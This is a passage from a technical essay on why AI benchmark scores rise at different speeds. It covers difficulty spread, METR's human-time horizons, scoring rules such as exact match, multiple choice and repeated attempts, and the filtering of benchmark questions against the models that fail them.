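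A benchmark can also have a high index before its scores have finished rising. On LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of questions, the index was 0.99 even though the top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the scores of future models might well spread out again.

The two strongest predictors, benchmark age and test-set size, are also weak evidence about steepness. Models have had more time to reach top scores on older benchmarks. The effect of test-set size is partly built into the index, because larger tests have smaller standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues weakened this link by using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, but did not remove it. If a benchmark with an index of 0.78 had ten times as many items and the same five scores, its index would fall to about 0.45. Their study provides evidence about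 when benchmarks stop separating the best models, but not about whether the difficulty-spread account is right.

### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would estimate three numbers for each benchmark on a common scale: the difficulty spread τ, the average squared item width s², and the width of the benchmark's curve. Researchers could then fit

width² = b₀ + b₁τ² + b₂s²

By the earlier formula, b₁ and b₂ should both be about 6.57 and b₀ should be close to zero.

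The data would have to come from models that range from very weak to very strong, without the gap in the middle that limits the study by Zhou and colleagues. There would be several models from different developers at each level of capability, and every model would answer every item several times. The data should cover benchmarks whose scores rose slowly as well as benchmarks whose scores rose quickly, with enough models to cover most of each rise.

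Even then, a good fit could be almost meaningless, because difficulties and sharpnesses estimated from a set of models will nearly always reproduce those models' scores. As with the groups of items, researchers should therefore split the models, estimating the item properties from one half and the widths from the other. Keeping each developer's models together would prevent closely related models from appearing in both halves.

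The test would be stronger if the difficulty estimates didn't depend on answers to the items being tested. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) predicts the difficulty of software repairs from the structure of the task, for example whether the fix is a single compact change or involves several places in the code. Measuring these features requires no new model runs, and the predicted chances of success can serve as difficulty scores. If benchmarks whose items have similar predicted difficulties rose faster, it would be hard to attribute the result to the fitting method.

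Errors in the estimated item difficulties need correcting because they make a benchmark look more varied in difficulty than it is. If the true spread were 0.2 and the typical error 0.3 per item, the measured spread would be 0.36. Small benchmarks add further uncertainty, because even with perfect measurements, a sample of 30 items gives the spread for that type of problem only to within about 13%.

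A single capability scale also hides differences in what models are good at. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for these differences by placing each model and item in a shared space. A model is more likely to solve items close to it, after allowing for the model's overall ability and the item's difficulty. Applying the method to this test could show how much of an item's apparent bluntness comes from these differences. If they explain most of it, a benchmark's width would depend heavily on which companies' models one includes.

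The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of benchmarks. Suppose differences in τ² explain half of the variation in squared width. With 20 benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 15% to 77%, which would be enough to show that spread matters, but not that it is the main cause. With 60 benchmarks, the interval would narrow to about 31% to 66%.

The account would be confirmed if b₁ were close to 6.57 and differences in τ² explained most of the variation in width. For example, spreads might range from 0.2 to 0.8 while item widths stayed between 0.3 and 0.5. Groups of similarly difficult items should then also rise clearly faster than the benchmarks they come from.

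If item widths varied a lot and difficulty spreads only a little, the formula could fit perfectly and the account would still be wrong about the main cause. Ho and colleagues would also be wrong to read the slope as a measure of difficulty spread, because the slope would mostly measure item width. The account would fail more completely if b₁ were close to zero despite accurate measurements, or if benchmarks with the same difficulty spread and item width still had very different overall widths.

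## Does human task time give an independent check?

Most of the item difficulties discussed so far come from AI models' own answers, so using them to test the difficulty-spread account is partly circular. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that such estimates depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks went into the fit. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead rates a task by how long skilled people take to finish it, so its ratings don't depend on AI models' answers. If human time also predicts how hard tasks are for AI, scores should rise faster on tasks that all take people about an hour than on tasks that range from seconds to days.

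### From task length to time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of 170 tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve:

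chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, while h and β describe the model. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of tasks that it completes half the time. This is the item curve from earlier, with log₂ t as the difficulty, log₂ h as the capability and β as the sharpness, so one unit of difficulty is a doubling of task length. METR puts the average β on its suite at roughly 0.6, which means that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

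A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How long should the climb take?

The tasks in METR's original suite take humans from 1 second to 16 hours, a 57,600-fold range, or 15.8 doublings. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and perhaps every four months in 2024. At those rates, the horizon would take between 5.3 and 9.2 years to move from the shortest task to the longest.

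The horizon would take 12 to 21 months to cross a set of tasks whose lengths span only three doublings. But the score would take longer to climb, because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, going from 10% to 90% would take 4.39/0.6, or 7.3, doublings of the horizon even if all the tasks were the same length. The table includes this effect for the three parts of METR's suite, using the same β and assuming that task lengths are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

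| Task set | Human time | Range in doublings | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Years, at 4 to 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 8 hours | 0 | 7.3 | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| Hypothetical narrow set | 30 minutes to 4 hours | 3 | 7.7 | 2.6 to 4.5 |
| SWAA (single steps of software work) | 1 to 30 seconds | 4.9 | 8.2 | 2.7 to 4.8 |
| HCAST (varied software tasks) | 1 minute to 30 hours | 10.8 | 11.1 | 3.7 to 6.5 |
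| Whole suite | 1 second to 16 hours | 15.8 | 14.3 | 4.8 to 8.3 |

METR usually gives 16 hours as the upper limit for the suite, although Kwa and colleagues list HCAST tasks of up to 30 hours, which would add less than one doubling to the range. Narrowing the range of task times from 15.8 doublings to three roughly halves the climb from low to high scores, and narrowing it more has little further effect.

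The suite's history fits this fairly well. With evenly spread task lengths, scores should pass 10% at a horizon of about 2 seconds and 90% at about 9 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. That is 14.4 doublings in seven years. This agreement is not a strong test, because the doubling times come from the same horizons.

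The raw scores fit less well. If task lengths were evenly spread, a model would complete half of the tasks at a horizon of 4 minutes, close to GPT-4's in 2023. The best models did not complete about half until early 2025, when their horizons were one to two hours. Kwa and colleagues gave less weight to tasks that belonged to large groups of similar tasks, which probably made longer tasks count for more of the score. They also found that success dropped abruptly between the SWAA tasks, all under a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks, so the two sets differ in more than length.

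METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. At 89 days per doubling, the rise from low to high scores on the original suite would take 3.5 years instead of 7.7, even with the same tasks.

### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

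A β of 0.6 makes individual tasks look very blunt, in large part because human time doesn't capture all the differences in their difficulty. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Two runs of the agent would therefore agree on at least five-sixths of these tasks, compared with half if every task were a coin flip.

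The same pattern holds across the suite. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. If task length alone determined a model's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Some of these stable differences between tasks may be particular to one model, but Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between models. Part of that correlation comes from task length, since every model does better on short tasks.

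RE-Bench's tasks all count as eight hours long, but they may still differ in difficulty for AI models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes a related distinction between an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length and an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The two would be the same if length captured difficulty completely, but Moss argues that they can give 80% horizons an order of magnitude apart.

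For the whole suite, the range of lengths accounts for about 70% of the squared width in the calculation, and the gradual fall in success accounts for the other 30%. Some of that 30% also comes from difficulty spread, so 70% probably understates how much spread contributes, as long as the lengths are spread as evenly as the calculation assumes.

### Range, sharpness and pace in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to existing benchmarks. These included tests of science and mathematics (GPQA Diamond, MATH and the OTIS Mock AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench and SWE-Bench Verified), computer use (OSWorld and WebArena), video understanding (Video-MME) and simulated robotics (RLBench). METR also used data on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed β was 0.6, so those benchmarks provide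 no evidence about sharpness. The table shows the cases that best help explain why speeds differ.

| Benchmark | Human time | Fall in success with length | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | 1 second to 16 hours | β about 0.6 | 7 months, perhaps 4 in 2024 |
| LiveCodeBench | 4 to 80 minutes | much steeper | 2 to 6 months |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 5 minutes to 4 hours | similar for weak and strong models | about 3 months |
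| GPQA Diamond | narrow range | weak for the best models | 2 to 6 months |
| Video-MME | under 2 minutes to 1 hour of video | very weak | none estimated |
| Tesla driving | no fixed set of tasks | assumed | about 20 months |

On LiveCodeBench, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. Its task lengths are rules of thumb: 8 minutes for a typical easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, with a range around each. METR calculated that if success fell only as steeply as on its own suite, hard problems would have to take 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of five times, to explain the gap in success rates. That implies a slope, β, of about 1.4, at which the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.6 doublings, compared with 8.0 if β were 0.6. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. If so, the slope is steep partly because the time estimates understate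 the range of difficulty.

The time horizon's doubling time also affects how long a climb takes. On tasks of equal length with β at 0.6, a climb of 7.3 doublings would take 22 months at the AIME's doubling time and 12 years at Tesla's. Horizons on the computer-use benchmarks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning, but doubled at a similar rate. Their shorter horizons delay their midpoints by about two years without slowing their climbs.

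The OTIS Mock AIME allows a comparison between predicted and observed rise times. Thomas Kwa of METR, who had taken the real exam four times, assumed that the longest question takes about 24 minutes and the shortest about 5, a fivefold difference. METR then adjusted for the chance that a good contestant fails, which is 2% on the first question and 90% on the last. The adjusted times run from about 5 minutes to 4 hours, or 5.6 doublings. At three months per doubling, scores should take about 25 months to climb if β is 0.6, and 13 months if every question is perfectly sharp. The best scores took about 12 months to make the climb. Either the questions are very sharp, or progress during the climb, when the first reasoning models appeared, was faster than average.

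The climb on METR's suite took seven times as long as the climb on the AIME. If the AIME questions are perfectly sharp, the product of three ratios explains most of this gap: 2.8 for the wider range of lengths, 1.1 for less sharp tasks and 1.9 for slower doubling. The wider range contributes most, as the difficulty-spread account predicts. But this split depends heavily on the AIME estimates. Without the adjustment for failed attempts, the AIME's range would be only 2.3 doublings. At three months per doubling, the AIME's 12-month climb would then require a β of about 1.2, twice the average on METR's suite, and the difference in sharpness could matter as much as the difference in range.

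### Where human time predicts little

For many kinds of work, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US economy. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. A tenfold increase in task length divided the odds of success by 1.3, compared with 2.9 in their reanalysis of METR's data. In about half of the job families, they found no statistically significant relation between task length and success.

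The doubling time is also misleading when success falls only slightly as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task that frontier models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with seven months on METR's suite. Yet success on tasks of about 90 minutes rose only from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Their slope is equivalent to a β of only 0.08 per doubling, so on tasks of one length the climb from 10% to 90% would take about 12 years. On METR's suite, where β is 0.6, it would take 4.3 years. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the relation between task length and success, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks are more deterministic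 and have success criteria that a program can check.

The problem is even clearer with video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A video's length is a poor guide even to how long a person needs, since a viewer can skip through it. A benchmark like this can cover a huge range of video lengths without varying widely in difficulty. METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

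Human time can be a poor guide to difficulty within METR's own suite too. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which better predicted success on unseen tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range span almost four doublings in length but hardly vary in average difficulty, so scores on the short and long ones should rise almost together. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This correction brings back some of the circularity, because it estimates difficulty from AI results.

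The measured length also depends on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If this ratio varies with difficulty, it stretches or compresses the range, whereas a constant ratio would only shift the midpoint. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the ratio varied on SWE-Bench Verified, where the time ratings assume an engineer who already knows the code. Time horizons on that benchmark doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's suite for models from 2024.

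Human completion times are least reliable for long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had successful human timings for only five of them. Partly for this reason, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of uncertain human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

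*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of evaluations that METR published in November 2026. The set adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Adding longer, more open-ended tasks widens the range of lengths but also introduces difficulty that length does not measure, so the crossing time can no longer be calculated from length alone.

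Another way to measure difficulty independently of whether models solve a task is to rate what the task demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items, and the ratings helped predict whether other models would succeed on benchmarks not used to train the predictor. The spread of these levels within a benchmark could be used to estimate its difficulty spread where human time is not a good measure, although a single test would require combining the 18 scales into one.

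## How do scoring rules and answer formats change steepness?

A benchmark's steepness depends on its scoring rule as well as its items, so scores on two benchmarks with the same spread of difficulty can rise at different speeds. The same answers can produce a more gradual curve if each correct part earns credit than if any mistake reduces the item's score to zero.

### When every step must be right

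Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the model earns the point only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the expected score is

score = pⁿ

Raising the per-step success rate p from 90% to 99% lifts the score on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. The jump is this large partly because the improvement in p is itself large, cutting errors to a tenth. The log-odds of p are a fairer scale for comparing tasks, because they rise linearly with capability if each step has a logistic item curve. On this scale p improves by 2.4 units, which could take the score on a one-step task from 23% to 77%. The 20-step task therefore gains 70 points, compared with 54 for the one-step task.

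| Steps | Step reliability for scores of 10%, 50% and 90% | Midpoint in log-odds of p | Width in log-odds of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 50%, 90% | 0 | 4.39 |
| 5 | 63.1%, 87.1%, 97.9% | 1.91 | 3.31 |
| 20 | 89.1%, 96.6%, 99.5% | 3.34 | 3.14 |
| 100 | 97.7%, 99.3%, 99.9% | 4.97 | 3.10 |

Going from one step to 20 shrinks the width by 29%. Adding more steps hardly narrows it further, because the width never falls below 3.08. The midpoint still moves by about 0.69 units each time the number of steps doubles. Models therefore start to solve long tasks much later than short ones, but their scores then take almost as long to rise.

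The narrowing affects only the item curves, so it matters most when the items are similar in difficulty. With s = 0.4 on one-step items, requiring 20 correct steps reduces a benchmark's width from 1.06 to 0.78 capability units if the difficulty spread is 0.1, but only from 2.29 to about 2.2 if the spread is 0.8. Mixing short and long tasks can make the benchmark wider instead. If half the tasks have five steps and half have 100, the width is 5.2 log-odds units, more than for one-step tasks.

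*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. On a benchmark of single steps, these improvements would add 9 points and then 0.9 points, so progress would seem to slow. A sudden rise on a benchmark of long agent tasks therefore doesn't require a sudden improvement in the individual steps.

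### Dependent steps and repaired mistakes

Steps in real tasks are rarely independent. If some attempts go well throughout and others go badly throughout, a 20-step task behaves like one with fewer steps. In the extreme case, where a single event decides all 20 steps, the score is p and the width returns to 4.39.

Sinha and colleagues tested dependence by asking models to keep a running total. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then a new word to add every turn. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. This happened with larger models too, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned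 before answering.

This weakness matters less when every step must be right, because the first error already fails the task and any errors that follow from it can't lower the score further. Under partial credit, those later errors would lower the score. They also make recovery harder on tasks where the model can still fix its mistakes.

Self-correction can change the slope more than the number of steps does. On a 20-step task, repairing a fixed 80% of errors moves the midpoint 1.8 log-odds units earlier and increases the width somewhat, to 3.8. But the climb can become much steeper if models also get better at repairing errors. If the chance of repairing an error always equals the chance of getting a step right, the width falls to 1.8. After reading 63 failed runs, Kwa and colleagues judged that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

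Despite this, success on METR's tasks changes more gradually than it would if each step succeeded or failed independently. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, which would make the tasks a model completes 80% of the time about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. On a benchmark whose tasks are all the same length, the climb from low to high scores would take 4.4 doublings of the time horizon under a constant risk, compared with 7.3 at METR's average slope.

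METR's curve might be gradual because the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task, or because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve this gradual cannot distinguish the two explanations, but repeated runs can help. If the average risk is constant or falling, the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time should be at most half the length at which a single run does. In METR's original data, it was more than half for all five frontier models, which counts against a falling risk and leaves differences between tasks as the more likely explanation. This result assumes that runs from different batches are independent, and in METR's enlarged suite it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

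### Partial credit and apparently sudden abilities

Around 2022, several groups reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly at a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules had created these jumps. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 models answer multiplication and addition problems, then scored the same answers in two ways. Performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size when only an exact answer earned credit, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens were wrong. They also tested more problems and found that the small models' exact-match accuracy was above chance but too low for a small test to detect.

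On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

Their explanation uses the same formula as Fogelson and colleagues, with model size in place of compute. On a logarithmic size axis, answer length shifts the curve sideways without changing its width, because length only multiplies the prediction error per token. In this formula, exact-match scoring therefore makes scores rise later, but not more steeply. The jumps probably looked so abrupt because there were only four models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and most fell on the flat start of the curve for long answers.

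Later studies found jumps that the scoring rule does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. Performance still began to improve only after prediction error on the training text fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks where abrupt gains remain, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English.

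Chance in training can also produce jumps in scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results formed separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error. If researchers do only one training run at each model size, a lucky run can look like an ability that appears suddenly at that size.

### Multiple choice

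On four-option questions, the correction for the guessing floor is

rescaled score = (raw score − 0.25) / 0.75

Rescaling scores so that the 25% floor counts as 0% turns a raw score of 40% into 20%, 62.5% into 50%, and 85% into 80%. The raw score can rise only 75 points instead of 100, so each unit of capability adds a quarter fewer raw points. The midpoint and width of the climb stay the same when measured between floor and ceiling.

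Raw scores on a benchmark with a guessing floor are misleading when compared with scores on a benchmark without one. If the floor is 25%, a raw score of 50% is only a third of the way from the floor to 100%, and models reach it ln 2/α capability units before the midpoint of that range. With a slope α of 4 and progress of 0.55 units a year, they reach 50% about four months before the midpoint.

The guessing floor also makes early improvement hard to detect. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of 4.3 points. A model that is 10% of the way from the floor to a perfect score has an expected raw score of 32.5%, which a lucky guesser could reach. Weak models also don't necessarily score exactly 25%, so Krajewski and colleagues estimated each benchmark's floor from the average score of ten very small models.

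Multiple-choice scores also depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option. The model answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if all of it is on one.

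One study measured how scoring rules affect the correlation between benchmark results and training compute, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the study used the answer's probability relative to the listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Using the Brier score instead did not restore them, although in 2023 it had made apparent jumps in scores disappear.

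When success on a question depends less closely on compute, its item curve is less steep. Scoring by multiple-choice accuracy should therefore tend to flatten a benchmark's curve. This may partly explain why Hu and colleagues found far more reversals between weaker and stronger models on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, than on MATH.

The way a model gives its choice matters too. In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the lettered format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, compiled published ARC Challenge scores in both formats:

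| Model | Cloze format | Lettered format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 2-13B | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3-8B | 60.2% | 78.6% |

After correcting for guessing, the gain in log-odds from Llama 2-7B to Llama 3-8B is about 3.6 times as large in the lettered format as in the cloze format. The questions and models are the same, so the difference must come from the format and other details of the evaluation. However, three models are too few to estimate a slope, and the formats don't measure quite the same skill. The last two models are nearly tied in the cloze format but 11 points apart in the lettered one.

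Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters at 11 stages of training, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared pairs of evaluation setups that differed in one choice to see which one's scores rose more consistently during training. The lettered format's scores rose more consistently in 2% of comparisons for the small models and 30% for the larger ones. Accuracy rose more consistently than measures based on probabilities in 9% of comparisons for the small models and 53% for the larger ones.

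Lettered accuracy therefore seems to stay flat until models have learned the format, and to track their progress better afterwards. This delays the rise in scores and could make it steeper once it starts. Qian and colleagues did not measure slopes, and they consider their evidence for an effect of model size only suggestive because they had just three larger models.

### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, its ceiling is 95%. Dividing scores by that ceiling gives the same midpoint and slope as a correct key would, as long as the errors are equally common among easy and hard items.

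Wrong answer keys lower the highest score a model can reach, and unless scores are rescaled to that ceiling, the climb from low to high scores looks too long. If 5% of the keys are wrong, going from a raw 10% to a raw 90% takes a 14% larger gain in capability than it would with correct keys. If 8% are wrong, it takes a 35% larger gain, because 90% is then close to the ceiling, where the curve is nearly flat. If 10% or more are wrong, even a perfect model would not score above 90%. The first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had a 40% error rate, so a raw score of 50% was already five-sixths of the way to the 60% ceiling.

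### Several attempts per item

Some benchmarks give credit for an item if any of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

score = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This is the mirror image of pⁿ, so with 20 attempts the midpoint comes 3.34 log-odds units earlier and the width is again 3.14. The formula applies to one question at a time, because extra attempts help little on questions that a model almost always or almost never solves. Truong and colleagues therefore apply it to each question and then average the results.

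In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) changed only the number of attempts. They tested the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K. They used the same kind of formula as Krajewski and colleagues, with an added term for a plateau:

−ln(score) = E + A / Fᵅ

As the number of attempts increased from one to 10,000, the exponent α rose from 0.121 to 0.375, and the plateau term E fell from about 2 to zero. If the width of the climb, measured up to each curve's own ceiling, is 1.34/α orders of magnitude of compute, it shrank from about 11 to 3.6.

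The direction of this effect is credible because Krajewski and colleagues also found that extra attempts on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, help more when models have more training compute, which makes the compute curve steeper. The size of the effect is less certain because, with a single attempt, the Pythia models cover only the start of the rise in scores, and the fitted plateau is about 14%, far below the scores of later models. The LLaMA and Qwen families had widths of only 2.0 to 2.8 orders of magnitude on the same benchmark.

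In theory, how much independent attempts can narrow an item's curve also depends on the curve's shape. If the log-odds of success rise linearly with capability, the attempts can narrow the curve by at most 30%. If each item instead follows the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, 100 attempts would make its rise about one-fifth as wide on the compute axis.

A stricter rule gives credit only if every attempt succeeds. In Zhao's statistical model, this rule moves the midpoint without changing the slope. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when all four runs had to succeed than when only a single run was scored. If time horizons double every four to seven months, the stricter rule delays the midpoint by about five to nine months.

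### How much of the variation can scoring explain?

Scoring probably explains a minor part of the largest well-measured difference, between WeirdML and ARC-AGI, where WeirdML is about 2.6 times as wide. If every ARC-AGI item required 20 correct steps, while WeirdML gave credit for each step separately, the step calculation would account for a factor of at most 1.4. It would reach 1.4 only if all items within each benchmark were equally difficult. Large improvements in self-correction could reduce the remaining factor of about 1.9, but nobody appears to have measured this on either benchmark.

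The benchmarks with complete curves differ in width by only about a quarter on the capability index, so different scoring rules could in principle produce the whole difference. But scoring rules are unlikely to explain the gap between GSM8K and the OTIS Mock AIME, because both require an exact final answer.

Scoring could matter more when comparing multiple-choice benchmarks with free-answer ones. At a fixed model size, scores rose much more slowly on MMLU-Pro, which is multiple-choice, than on the free-answer MATH Level 5. The two benchmarks also differ in how much knowledge they require, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of format. Testing the same models on MMLU-Pro's questions with and without the answer options would separate the two effects, at least for questions that make sense without the options.

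## How do question selection, targeted training and the pace of progress change the speed?

Scores on two benchmarks with the same scoring rule can rise at different speeds because the benchmarks' builders selected questions differently, because AI developers trained for only one of them, or because scores on one rose during a period when AI was improving faster.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

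A new benchmark attracts more attention if current models do badly on it. Benchmark creators are commonly advised to make scores as low as possible at launch, and shash42's blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?* cites advice from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-Bench, as an example. A simple way to get low scores is to write many questions, test a leading model on them and keep only the ones it gets wrong.

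This removes the easy end of the difficulty distribution. If difficulties follow a normal distribution and the builder discards the easier half, the rest have a standard deviation of √(1 − 2/π), or 0.60, times the original. In the earlier example with a difficulty spread of 0.8 and an item width of 0.4, the spread falls to 0.48 and the benchmark's width falls from 2.29 to about 1.60. Discarding more questions narrows the curve further, but removing the first half has the largest effect:

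| Share of questions kept (the hardest) | Remaining spread | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 2.29 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Removing easy questions narrows the spread of difficulty when difficulties follow a bell curve, but it can widen the spread when they don't. Suppose that 85% of the questions have difficulty 0, and the other 15% are scattered around difficulty 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The whole set has a spread of 0.81. Removing the easy cluster raises the spread to 1, so scores on this benchmark rise more slowly after filtering.

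Builders also don't know the true difficulties. They only see which questions the model failed, and some of those are easy questions it missed by chance. If the filtering model's capability is at the midpoint of the original set, the questions it fails have a spread of 0.56 instead of 0.48, and the width is 1.76 instead of 1.60.

The model used for filtering scores 0% on the remaining questions because only questions it failed were kept, but another model of the same capability would solve some of them. In this example, the two models' results on a question have an underlying correlation of τ²/(τ² + s²), or 0.8. The first model fails 50% of the original questions, and about 40% of the original questions are failed by both models, so the second model solves about a fifth of the questions that remain. With a spread of 0.4 and an item width of 0.8, it would solve 44% of them. In that case, filtering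 hardly narrows the curve, from 2.29 to 2.26, yet the reported score could jump from 0% to 44% without any gain in capability.

shash42 describes the extreme case, in which a model fails 30% of the questions purely by chance. The next model should then solve 70% of those, even if it is no better. Real failures are not purely random, because some questions are harder for all models, but even a little randomness makes scores grow faster than capability.

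*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found this kind of regression toward the middle when it compared successive versions of Llama and Qwen models. The newer version mostly did better on questions that the older one usually failed, and worse on questions that the older one usually solved. Chance does not explain all of the changes. Llama 3.1, for instance, did worse in physics but better in economics, law and psychology. A benchmark built only from questions the older model failed would contain the questions where improvement was most likely and leave out most of those where performance fell.

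Few studies seem to measure the same benchmark before and after filtering. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) does so for a filter that removes guessable questions, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the answer options without the question, in eight random orders, and removed items on which it picked the right answer at least five times. Haiku's accuracy from the options alone was 38% on the full set and 20% on the 8,128 items that remained.

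GPT-5.6, a stronger model that played no part in the filtering, still picked the right answer for 51.5% of the remaining items without seeing the questions. The items the filter rejected were easy to guess in general, since eleven of twelve models scored between 52% and 79% on them. The results show that a low score for the model used as a filter is a poor guide to how the next model will do. Ovcharov measured guessing, so they don't show how filtering changed the spread of difficulty.

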